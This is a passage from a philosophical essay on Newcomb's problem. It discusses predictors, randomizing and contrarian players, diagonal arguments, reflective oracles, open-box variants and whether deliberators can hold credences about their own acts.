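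Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose a player takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, as Realist's game allows, and the forecast is "two boxes" with probability q. Because her choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor is right with probability q when she two-boxes and 1 − q when she one-boxes. These add up to 1, but a predictor who is right 90% of the time whichever choice she makes needs a sum of 1.8, so no joint distribution satisfies both descriptions. The same contradiction arises at every accuracy above one half, which is why they call the stipulation of a perfect predictor a "red herring". They conclude that the problem disappears once its author says which game is being played.

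Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. A two-boxer need only believe that her choice does not cause the forecast, not that the two are probabilistically independent. Neal cites David Lewis's insistence that CDT use unconditional probabilities.

A single distribution is enough to produce both recommendations. Suppose that half of all players have an earlier disposition toward one box and half toward two, that the predictor reads dispositions without error, and that nine players in ten act on theirs:

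| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The closed box is full with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 among one-boxers and 0.5 among all players. An EDT player uses the conditional probabilities and values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. A CDT player who has no idea which disposition she has uses the unconditional probability and values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. The two players agree on every number in the table but choose differently, so the dispute can't be only about which distribution the story describes.

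Wolpert and Benford can answer that this player is not free in Realist's sense, because if she could set her probabilities without regard to her disposition, the predictor would lose its skill. That is true, but this sense of freedom is very demanding, since it requires her choice to be statistically independent of her earlier state. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) also traces the disagreement to the meaning of freedom. It distinguishes "independent" free choice, which leads to taking two boxes, from "contingent" free choice, which leads to taking one. A compatibilist about free will can reject the demand for independence and still take both boxes, so neither definition settles the argument between EDT and CDT.

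Reading Fearful's game causally brings it no closer to the original story. Wolpert and Benford note that the player's choice would then influence the forecast, as if she moved first and the predictor saw what she did, whereas Newcomb's story puts the forecast first. They also say that the paradox would be unchanged if the algorithm made its "prediction" after the choice. That is true of the probabilities, which don't specify which event causes which. But the change could matter to a CDT player, who would take one box if the later forecast relied on traces her choice left.

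*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) starts with Realist's assumption that the forecast and the choice are independent, but reaches Fearful's answer, one-boxing. Its model of the problem, with prizes of $1 and $10, draws the forecast and the choice separately, each at even odds, and then conditions on the two being equal. One-boxing then yields $10 and two-boxing yields $1. But conditioning on a match discards every run in which the player takes both boxes and finds the large prize, and the dominance argument depends on those runs. The model fairly represents a perfect predictor, but it doesn't show that two-boxing with a fallible one is a mistake.

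### Players who toss a coin

The clash Wolpert and Benford found arises only for players whose choice is partly random. Someone who is sure to take one box, or sure to take both, can face an accurate predictor without contradiction, because her choice does not vary.

Under a rule Nozick gives in a note to his 1969 paper, the closed box is empty for players who randomize. Neal compares this to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. He points out that people commonly randomize in games, so it is odd to forbid it here. Nozick's rule is also hard to reconcile with the demand for a fair problem, since the payoff now depends on how the player decides as well as on which boxes she takes. One could answer that tossing a coin is a third option with its own prize.

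Without the rule, though, the stated accuracy may not apply to the player. In Neal's example of players who one-box with probability 0.8 or 0.2, a player who has settled on 0.8 knows that the forecast was one-boxing. With C again for a correct forecast and B for everything she knows, her probabilities are:

Pr(C | one-box & B) = 1

Pr(C | two-box & B) = 0

Pr(C | B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The predictor is 80% reliable for her on average but cannot tell one of her draws from another. This is Levi's objection again, applied to one player's possible draws instead of a population in which most people choose the same way. Given that she has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8, EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so it no longer conflicts with CDT.

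Neal considers weakening his condition so that only the average, Pr(C | B), has to equal R. A randomizing player can satisfy that, but the EDT argument for one-boxing does not use the average.

Neal's view that players in the standard problem have little reason to randomize is right for a player who knows nothing about how the predictor treats players who randomize. But if she knows that it detects her exact probability of one-boxing and predicts the likelier choice, she has a small incentive to randomize even under EDT. One-boxing with probability 0.51 gets her the million for certain and a 49% chance of the extra $1,000, for an expected $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 for one-boxing outright.

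Scott Aaronson's version, which Neal mentions, removes this incentive. If the predictor foresees that the player will one-box with probability p, it puts the million in the box with probability p. Under EDT her expected winnings are then p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest at p = 1. Under CDT she can no longer affect the chance that the box is full, so she does best with p = 0. The two theories still recommend different choices, although the predictor's accuracy falls to one half at p = 0.5. This seems better than Nozick's rule, because it applies the same rule to coin-tossers as to everyone else.

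Some apparent randomizing wouldn't stop a good enough predictor. A player might decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the sum until she works it out, so the result is random from her point of view, but a predictor who could simulate her thoughts in detail might foresee it.

### The hidden regress

Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that the problem's description refers to itself without end, so nobody can understand or solve it. Their argument applies whatever the prizes and whatever the predictor's accuracy or method. If they are right, adding facts to the story would not help, because no finite story would be enough.

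Maitzen and Wilson begin with a player who faces the two boxes but has no belief that their contents depend on a forecast. She should obviously take both, so this is not yet Newcomb's problem. She must also believe that the predictor has forecast *how many boxes she will take*. Maitzen and Wilson ask which circumstances this forecast concerns. It cannot concern the original circumstances, in which she has no belief about a forecast, because there the answer is trivially "two". So it must concern how many boxes she will take *when she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take*. But this longer phrase also ends with "how many boxes she will take", so the same question arises again, and answering it adds another clause, and so on.

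They think the only way to stop the regress is to let "how many boxes she will take" mean "two boxes". Then she believes that the predictor has forecast two-boxing and left the closed box empty, so the answer is trivial again. Newcomb's problem is therefore either trivial or infinitely long to describe.

The natural reply is that a finite description is enough, because the predictor can identify the event it forecasts without describing what the player believes. It might forecast which boxes a particular woman will carry out of a particular room at noon on Tuesday. She can read that description, believe that somebody has made such a forecast, and start deliberating. The predictor must take her belief into account, but the forecast doesn't have to mention it. Maitzen and Wilson reject "those circumstances!" as an answer to their question. It's hard to see why, since we often identify a situation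 by pointing to it or by giving its time and place. People easily understand a meeting invitation that mentions that everybody at the meeting will have received an invitation.

They anticipate a different reply, which drops the forecast. The player could simply accept that the closed box is probably full if she takes one box and probably empty if she takes both. They answer that a conditional probability given one-boxing exists only if one-boxing has a probability above zero, and that a rational player gives it a probability above zero only if she accepts those conditional probabilities. Each condition therefore requires the other, but both can still hold. The argument rules out a player who meets one condition without the other. A player who is still undecided, and who has heard about the predictor's success with earlier one-boxers, meets both.

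Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both would do better if both cooperated. If a player will cooperate only when she believes the other will, then what one player gets depends on what the other believes about her beliefs, and so on. They accept that nobody really understands this game either. But its rules and payoffs fit on a few lines, so it seems likelier that a short, clear description can lead to an endless series of beliefs.

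### Slezak's diagnosis

Maitzen and Wilson compare Newcomb's problem to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one approach only seems meaningful. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, accepts the comparison but rejects the lesson they draw from it. He argues that the liar sentence is paradoxical because it is meaningful and seems to be both true and false, and that Newcomb's problem is likewise clear and fully specified, but contradictory. He follows Jeffrey, who compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, which climbs continuously back to its starting point.

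Slezak's diagnosis is that the player is really playing against herself. He compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, in which taking both boxes corresponds to defecting. The predictor's forecast is a copy of her own decision, and when she tries to take it into account, she is trying to second-guess herself. He writes the result as a substitution:

(a) I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.

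(b) The predictor forecasts whatever I choose.

(c) So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

Since (c) is impossible, no choice is right. Slezak thinks the dispute between EDT and CDT is misconceived, and that the puzzle's persistence shows something about how people think about themselves, not about rational choice.

The weak point is (a), because no player has a reason to adopt it. Only one of the two ways of defying the forecast is attractive. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it forecast two-boxing, defying it means taking only the empty box and leaving with nothing. A two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the forecast, a one-boxer takes one, and neither policy contradicts (b).

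Statement (b) also requires a perfect predictor. The predictor in Slezak's own version is right 95% of the time, so the substitution fails because its prediction doesn't always match the player's choice. Even with a perfect predictor, (a) and (b) together prove only that nobody can always defy a predictor that is always right.

Slezak gives a further argument that no sensible causal story can rescue the problem. On Ellery Eells's account, an earlier state of the player's brain causes both the forecast and the choice, as a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Slezak objects that the only relevant brain state is the decision itself, because the player might change her mind after any earlier state, and that a decision cannot cause a forecast made before it. But forecasts normally rely on earlier states, and the possibility that the player changes her mind explains why the predictor sometimes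 errs.

His proposed experiment also counts against his diagnosis. He suggests using scalp electrodes to detect the brain activity that comes about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and having a computer fill the box accordingly. If this works, the problem is possible and has an ordinary causal structure of the kind Eells described. Neal objects that the player would have less than half a second to think after the forecast, when the problem requires ample time.

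Self-reference can still cause trouble for someone who reasons about her own choices, but she can guard against it without calling the problem contradictory. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposes a principle that forbids certain kinds of circular reasoning about what to choose, much as Bertrand Russell and others restricted self-reference to avoid logical paradoxes. The principle implies limits on predicting one's own choices like those Levi defends in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Slezak's contradiction could arise for a player who could read the forecast and was determined to falsify it, but in the standard problem she cannot read it.

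## The chooser who is told the prediction

Suppose the predictor has to announce its forecast before the player chooses, and the player is a contrarian, who always does the opposite of what she hears. Let P be the forecast and A her act, with 1 for taking one box and 0 for taking both. The forecast is correct only if P = A. But a contrarian's act is A = 1 − P, so a correct forecast would have to satisfy

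P = 1 − P

Neither 0 nor 1 does, so no correct announced forecast exists.

The proof doesn't depend on how much the predictor knows, how fast it calculates, whether the world is deterministic, or whether the player has a special kind of free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with two lights that flashes red when given the forecast "green" and green when given "red", which an ordinary circuit can do.

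Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used an experiment to argue that people who can defy guesses could also defy a predictor who knew everything about them. Somebody guesses at random whether a subject will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the subject turns the other way. A perfectly informed predictor would also have had to announce "left" or "right", so each guess has a one in two chance of matching that announcement. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the subject has almost certainly defied at least one announcement that the perfect predictor would have made.

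### The same proof in computer science

The halting problem is the task of writing a program, H, that correctly reports, for any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop or run for ever. No such program is possible. Suppose somebody has written H. She can then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H reports "stops", D runs for ever, and if H reports "runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports, so H's report is false.

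Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. D differs from each program in the diagonal cell, which records whether that program stops on its own text. In the forecasting case, H corresponds to the predictor, D to the contrarian, and stopping and running for ever to the contrarian's two acts.

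The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* puts the argument in a general form with three assumptions:

- Some process predicts every process correctly.
- Some process, when it receives a forecast of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Somebody can connect the two, so that the rebellious process receives the predictor's forecast.

A universal predictor, who can correctly tell anyone what they will do, cannot coexist with a rebel, who always does the opposite of what she is told. In the halting problem, people reject the universal predictor. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather, they usually conclude instead that something will stop him. For a person who reads a forecast and does the opposite, rejecting the universal predictor is much more plausible, because doing the opposite is so easy.

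D has to run H to get the forecast, so the argument depends on H finishing its calculation. A person who hears the forecast announced only has to listen. Ismael therefore thinks the halting problem is unnecessary. Seth Lloyd had used it to explain why people feel free, arguing that no general method can tell them in advance what they will decide. Ismael replies that even a predictor able to solve the halting problem would fail if it had to reveal its forecast to a contrarian.

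### Scriven's stronger claim

Social scientists already knew that announcing a forecast can make it false, as when a poll changes an election. They could reply that the forecaster should keep it secret. Scriven agreed that "secret predictions are still predictions," but he wanted to show that some choices make even a secret prediction impossible.

His contrarian is not told the forecast and has to work it out herself. She can take any of at least two options, and surprising the predictor is worth more to her than any difference between them. She knows exactly what information the predictor has and can calculate everything that follows from it before she must choose. If the information implies that she will take option *m*, she works this out and takes a different option. So the information implies either a false forecast or none.

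Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's proof in their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The predictor must have enough computing capacity to finish its forecast, or its failure shows only that it was a weak predictor, and the player must have enough to duplicate that forecast in order to defy it. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other uses. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

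The premise could fail if, for example, the predictor and the player must simulate each other, and each needs one more step than the other uses. A predictor with 1,001 steps can forecast the choice of a player who has 1,000, but a player with 1,002 can duplicate that predictor's forecast and defy it. The predictor and the player cannot each have more steps than the other, so at least one of them always fails to finish.

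Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some possible player it cannot predict, but they reject Scriven's stronger conclusion that some possible player defeats every predictor. They also consider a player with no limit on her calculations, who postpones her choice until she has either found the forecast or learned that the predictor can't finish. Nobody could predict her, but a predictor could be unlimited too. If both kept calculating until they finished, then either the Compatibility Premise would be true or neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

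Their argument also refutes the common suggestion that the predictor should allow for the contrarian by making a forecast and then reversing it. However many times the predictor reverses its forecast, a player who can duplicate its reasoning will reach the same final forecast and act against it.

### The paradox of predictability

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) describe a version in which the predictor has to write down its forecast at a fixed time before the choice, and the player learns what it wrote. The predictor and player no longer compete to out-calculate each other, because she needs only enough computing power to read one digit and pick the other, and extra speed doesn't help the predictor.

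This answers Lewis and Richardson only when the player sees the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven's version, in which she works it out herself, has the same structure, because she can calculate the forecast from the causes it shares with her own state. That is true if she can complete the calculation, but Lewis and Richardson questioned whether she can.

They also correct Scriven's claim that the available information implies either a false forecast or none. In a deterministic world, the complete facts about an earlier time, together with the laws of nature, imply what the contrarian will do. Suppose the predictor finds that neither answer would be correct and writes 0 by default. The contrarian reads it and does 1. An observer outside their world who knew the initial state and the laws could foresee both events and correctly forecast 1, provided that this forecast never reached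 the contrarian. The predictor inside the world can know all this too, but it still can't write the correct answer, because if it wrote 1, the contrarian would do 0.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the initial state determine both the written forecast and the act. Requiring a predictor inside the world to be correct adds a third equation, that the two be equal, and three equations in two unknowns may have no solution. The outside observer's forecast is a third unknown that affects nothing else, so it can always match the act.

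Ismael asks why determinism seemed to promise a perfect predictor inside the world. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who made the idea famous in 1814, imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle. Ismael argues that nothing inside the world could have that knowledge. A predictor could collect facts forever without learning that it had them all, and a single additional force could change the outcome. In relativity, signals from events that were outside the predictor's reach when it made the forecast can arrive before the act. She also points out that every route from the past to the contrarian's act goes through the forecast.

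*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on whether this is right, because nobody disputes that announcing a prediction can change the act it predicts.

The argument therefore rules out a correct forecast that the player can read, or compute in time to defy it, but not a sealed forecast, even one about a contrarian. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts a rebellious man called Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he hasn't seen its forecasts, which involves no contradiction. The argument also doesn't apply to the standard form of Newcomb's problem, because the player can't see the prediction before choosing.

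But the predictor can reveal its forecast without stating it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent refuses to insure a driver after reading his record. The driver infers that the agent expects him to have another accident, and may then drive more carefully. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts on its forecast by filling the box or leaving it empty, so a player who can see into the box can infer the forecast.

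### Forecasts that give a probability

A forecast need not name a single act. It can give a probability p that the player will one-box, and it is then correct if her chance of one-boxing, once she has heard it, really is p. Suppose that this chance is 0.9 − 0.6p, so that she leans against whatever she hears. If the predictor announces 0.9, her chance falls to 0.36, and if it announces 0.36, her chance rises to 0.684. But the equation

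p = 0.9 − 0.6p

has the solution p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. If the predictor announces 0.5625, her chance of one-boxing is 0.5625. This is a fixed point, a prediction that remains true after the player has learned of it.

A fixed point exists whenever the player's response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announced probability never makes her chance of one-boxing jump. Let r(p) be her chance of one-boxing after she hears p. Because r(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference r(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and at that point r(p) = p. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used fixed points to show that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it.

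Scriven thought that Simon and others had overstated this result, because people's responses may not be continuous. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate when they expect her to lose, but a tenth of the electorate deserts her once a poll predicts that she will win. She gets 45% if the poll gives her more than 50%, and 55% otherwise, so no published figure is correct. A jump at 50% is to be expected, since the predicted winner changes there. If only 3% of the electorate would desert her, the pollster could correctly publish 52%.

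Scriven also claimed that a contrarian can falsify probability forecasts as easily as definite ones. If the predictor says she will do something r% of the time, she does it (100 − r)% of the time. But this rule is continuous, so the predictor can defeat it by announcing 50%. She needs a rule with a jump, like Bob's. He refuses to do anything that the machine gives a probability of at least 50%, and does anything that it gives a lower probability. His chance of acting is therefore always 0 or 1, and never equals the announced probability.

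Even where a fixed point exists, the forecast may be of little use. A predictor that knows the chance is 0.5625 and always bets on the more likely act will be right only 56.25% of the time. The predictor in Newcomb's problem must also either put the million in the box or leave it out. It could use its probability to decide by lottery, but a player who can see inside the box learns the result, which is a definite forecast that she can defy.

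### Reflective oracles

The proof that fixed points exist fails at a jump, but mathematicians can repair it by letting the forecast be random there. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, did this for computer programs that predict one another. An oracle, in computer science, is an imagined device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. Theirs answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same oracle. It follows three rules:

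- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

A contrarian program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than 0.5, the program's probability of outputting 1 would be above 0.5, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so q would be 1. If q were more than 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so q would be 0. Only q = 0.5 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random in that case.

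Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer consistently about every such program at once. They use a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that permit a range of values at some points. Bob's response jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, with nothing in between. The oracle's probability of answering yes also changes from 0 to 1 at the threshold, but it can take any value in between at the threshold itself, so no gap prevents a fixed point.

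Reflective oracles were meant to treat players in a game as ordinary parts of the world. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the choices match, the second if they differ. If both are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. If both consult a reflective oracle and follow CDT, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always reach an equilibrium in games of this kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) still uses reflective oracles to stop the regress in which players reason about each other's reasoning.

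A reflective oracle is a mathematical idealization, and it doesn't let Newcomb's predictor forecast a contrarian better than chance. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle whether the contrarian is more likely than not to one-box, fills the box according to the answer, and shows her the answer. She defies it every time, so every forecast is wrong, even though the oracle's implied probability of 50% is correct. If she instead consults the oracle separately and defies the answer she gets, the predictor is right half the time. With a reflective oracle, programs can reason about each other's probabilities without contradiction, but a contrarian who sees a definite forecast still falsifies it.

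### Newcomb's problem with both boxes open

Now suppose that both boxes are open, so that the player can see whether the large one holds the million before she chooses. One could object that this version is incoherent, because she can read the forecast and defy it. Whether that is so depends on the player. She can respond to a full box in two ways and to an empty box in two ways, which makes four possible players:

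| Player | If the large box is full | If it is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Two-boxer | Takes both | Takes both | "Two boxes" |
| Compliant player | Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Contrarian | Takes both | Takes one | Neither |

The one-boxer and the two-boxer cause no difficulty, because each makes the same choice whether or not they see the prediction, so exactly one forecast is correct for each.

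Only the contrarian makes an accurate prediction impossible. Lowering the required accuracy from 100% to 99% or 60% doesn't help, because the predictor is always wrong about her. But like the player in Slezak's substitution, she loses money by defying a forecast of two-boxing. She must therefore value defiance at more than $1,000, which violates Neal's condition that players care only about the money.

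The compliant player raises the opposite problem. Either forecast would come true, so the story doesn't determine what she finds in the box. A perfect record with compliant players is no evidence of skill, because a predictor that tosses a coin would also be right about them every time. The story is complete only if it specifies which forecast the predictor makes when either would be correct.

Rummens and Cuypers call a compliant player a "fatalist" and regard her as an exception. They expect that when an act depends on the forecast of it, there will generally be no correct forecast. Counting the possible responses doesn't support this. With two options, only one of the four players defeats every forecast. With n options, the proportion of response rules that have no fixed point, and so no correct forecast, is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which rises toward about 37% as n grows. These proportions don't measure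 how common such people are, but they show that a forecast can influence an act without making correct prediction impossible.

All four players fit into the problem if the predictor follows a more precise rule: it fills the large box if and only if the player would take just that box *on seeing it full*. The prediction then concerns only the player's response to seeing the box full, and each player has a single such response. The contrarian would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She sees this and takes only the empty box, but this doesn't falsify the prediction, which didn't cover what she would do on seeing the box empty.

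The phrase "on seeing it full" matters, since the predictor could just as well ask what the player would do on seeing the box *empty*. That rule also gives a definite problem, but a different one:

| Player | Winnings if the predictor asks about a full box | Winnings if it asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Compliant player | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
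| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The contrarian does worst under one rule and best under the other. "The predictor fills the box if it expects you to take one box" could describe either rule, so two people who disagree about the open-box version should first check that they have the same rule in mind.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a conditional forecast of this kind in a case called Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million *after receiving a certain message*. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains this procedure and asks for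 the money.

The story is consistent for every agent, because there is a fact about how the agent would respond to the message even if it never arrives. An agent that would pay receives the message when there is no scandal, so it expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue against EDT, which recommends paying once the message has arrived because paying is then evidence that there is no scandal.

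A coherent open-box problem also tests something different from the original. Once a player sees the million, her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. If the predictor is slightly fallible, EDT therefore agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. FDT recommends taking one box, because the predictor forecast how she would respond to a full box. If the predictor is perfect, she can be certain that she will take one box, and EDT's formula for probabilities conditional on her taking both reduces to 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*.

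The more precise rule makes the predictor's record harder to check. When the box is empty, the forecast was about what the player would do if she saw a full box, so nothing she does can confirm or refute it. A list of correct forecasts can therefore include only players who found the million. If the player is a computer program, anyone can check the forecasts for empty boxes by running the program with a full box as its input. With human players, the predictor could fill a few boxes at random, regardless of its forecasts, and count how many of the people it expected to take both boxes did so.

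## The chooser who forecasts her own choice

A player who cannot see the predictor's forecast can still forecast her own choice. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate whichever choice she makes and, while still deciding, she thinks she is 70% likely to take one box. She can use this 70%, her act credence, to calculate the probability that the closed box holds the million as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

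Isaac Levi denies that the chooser should reason from a forecast of her own choice while she is still making it. He argues that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that nobody can decide what to do and, at the same time, estimate how likely she is to do it. He thinks it follows that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and that EDT and CDT do not really conflict over it.

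Levi's weak thesis is that a deliberating player must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. She could still give an option probability zero, because an event with probability zero can be possible. For example, the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could fail to approach one half, although the probability of this is zero. Levi's strong thesis is that she should not assign any probability to any of her options, but she can be certain that she will choose one of them. The player who says 70% violates only the strong thesis.

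### Levi's betting argument

A standard way to measure someone's credence is to find the highest price she would pay for a bet. If she would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.6. Levi applies this method to a person's own acts. Suppose that she can do *a*, which is worth 10 to her, or *b*, which is worth 7, and that somebody offers her a ticket that pays 2 if she does *a*. She now has four options. If the ticket costs 1.50, they are worth:

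| | Buys the ticket | Refuses the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Does *a* | 10 + 2 − 1.50 = 10.50 | 10 |
| Does *b* | 7 − 1.50 = 5.50 | 7 |

At any price below 2, her best option is to buy the ticket and do *a*. Above 2, she does better to refuse the ticket and still do *a*. The most she would pay is therefore 2, the whole prize, so her betting rate (that price divided by the prize) is 1.

If betting rates measure credence, she is certain that she will do *a*. By the weak thesis, *b* is then not one of her options, because her beliefs rule it out. If several acts were equally good, she would be certain of choosing one of them, and her beliefs would rule out the worse acts in the same way. The available options would always be exactly the best ones. A theory of choice is supposed to narrow the available options down to the best, so it would never exclude anything. Levi sees no contradiction in this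 result, but he calls it "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He avoids it by denying that she has credences about her options.

Wlodek Rabinowicz criticized this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). Someone who doubts that she will do *a* after buying the ticket would be wary of paying almost the whole prize for it. Rabinowicz says she may be prepared to buy the ticket and do *a* without being prepared to buy the ticket considered on its own. Levi answers that the combination is one of her options, so she has no reason to doubt that *a* will follow. In his view, a bet "on its own" belongs to a different situation, in which she does not control whether *a* or *b* happens, and he accepts that she can have probabilities there.

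Levi is right about his own example, but his answer weakens the step from betting rates to credences. She will pay almost the whole prize because she can make sure that the ticket wins, whatever she expected to do before the offer. The problem is clearer with a ticket on the worse act. If the ticket pays 100 when she does *b*, buying it and doing *b* is worth 107 minus the price, which is more than 10 whenever the price is below 97. Her betting rate is then 0.97 for *b* and 1 for *a*, but the probabilities of two acts that exclude each other cannot add up to 1.97. The problem disappears if the prize is smaller than 3, the difference in value between the acts, because she would then pay nothing for a ticket on *b*, but a credence should not depend on the size of the prize.

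Ties cause a similar problem. Rabinowicz points out that if *a* and *b* were equally good, Levi's argument would make the chooser certain that she would choose each. Levi rightly replies that nobody would buy both tickets at the full prize each, but the chooser would still pay almost the full prize for either ticket if it were offered alone.

The same difficulty arises in Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, which defines degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare his model to a bank of switches, each of which the agent sets to accept or decline a gamble. The settings reveal her credences about everything except those choices. Measuring her credence that she will accept gamble A would require offering her a second gamble on whether she accepts A. But the second gamble would only add a fixed reward for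 accepting A, so her response would not reveal any expectation about what she will do.

Levi's thesis therefore holds in Ramsey's model. Liu and Price add that the model is easy to extend. Suppose a person carries a digital assistant that estimates her next choice from her purchases and restaurant bookings, and we count its estimates as hers wherever she has none. The combined system has credences about her present options. Rabinowicz rightly concludes that the connection between credences and betting rates is "not as tight as one might initially be tempted to think". Levi accepts that his argument assumes credences and betting rates coincide, but he thinks a credence with no bearing on bets or expected values would be useless.

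The last step of the betting argument has a separate weakness, which is that being certain you will not do something does not make you unable to do it. Someone may be certain that she will not spend her savings on a horse because she has compared the horse with her other plans. Her certainty then results from the comparison that a theory of choice is meant to guide. The theory would have nothing to do only if she were certain before she compared the options. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the argument from betting and the argument from vacuity, which claims that a theory of choice would have nothing to do.

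### Whether act credences do any work

Wolfgang Spohn argues against act credences without appealing to bets. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he restates a principle he first published in 1977, that a model of a decision should include only what is relevant to making it. A person forms an intention from her beliefs and desires. She may then infer that she will do what she intends, but this belief plays no part in forming the intention.

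He is right about EDT, whose formula uses only probabilities given each act, never the probability of the act itself. With R = 0.9, its values stay at $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, whether the player thinks it 10% or 90% likely that she will one-box. One obstacle is that textbooks usually define the probability of S given A as Pr(S & A)/Pr(A), which requires a probability for the act. (The definition breaks down when Pr(A) is zero, which also causes trouble for a program that can prove what it will do.)

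Hájek objects that if Levi and Spohn were right, gaps in people's credences would threaten the foundations of Bayesian theory whenever anyone deliberated. This objection has force only against people who keep the textbook definition of conditional probability as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. One can instead take conditional probabilities as basic, as Ramsey did. A player can then believe that the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers without having any view on whether she will one-box.

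Under CDT, act credences do affect the calculation, because they help determine the unconditional probabilities in its formula. The states in that formula are what Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls "dependency hypotheses", full specifications of how the things the player cares about might depend on what she does. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the closed box is full and that it is empty. Let *q* be her credence that she will one-box. With R = 0.9, the box is full with probability

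0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

| Credence that she will one-box | Probability that the box is full | CDT value of one-boxing | CDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Both values rise by $800,000 as *q* goes from 0 to 1, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. Her act credence therefore changes how much she expects to get but not what she should do.

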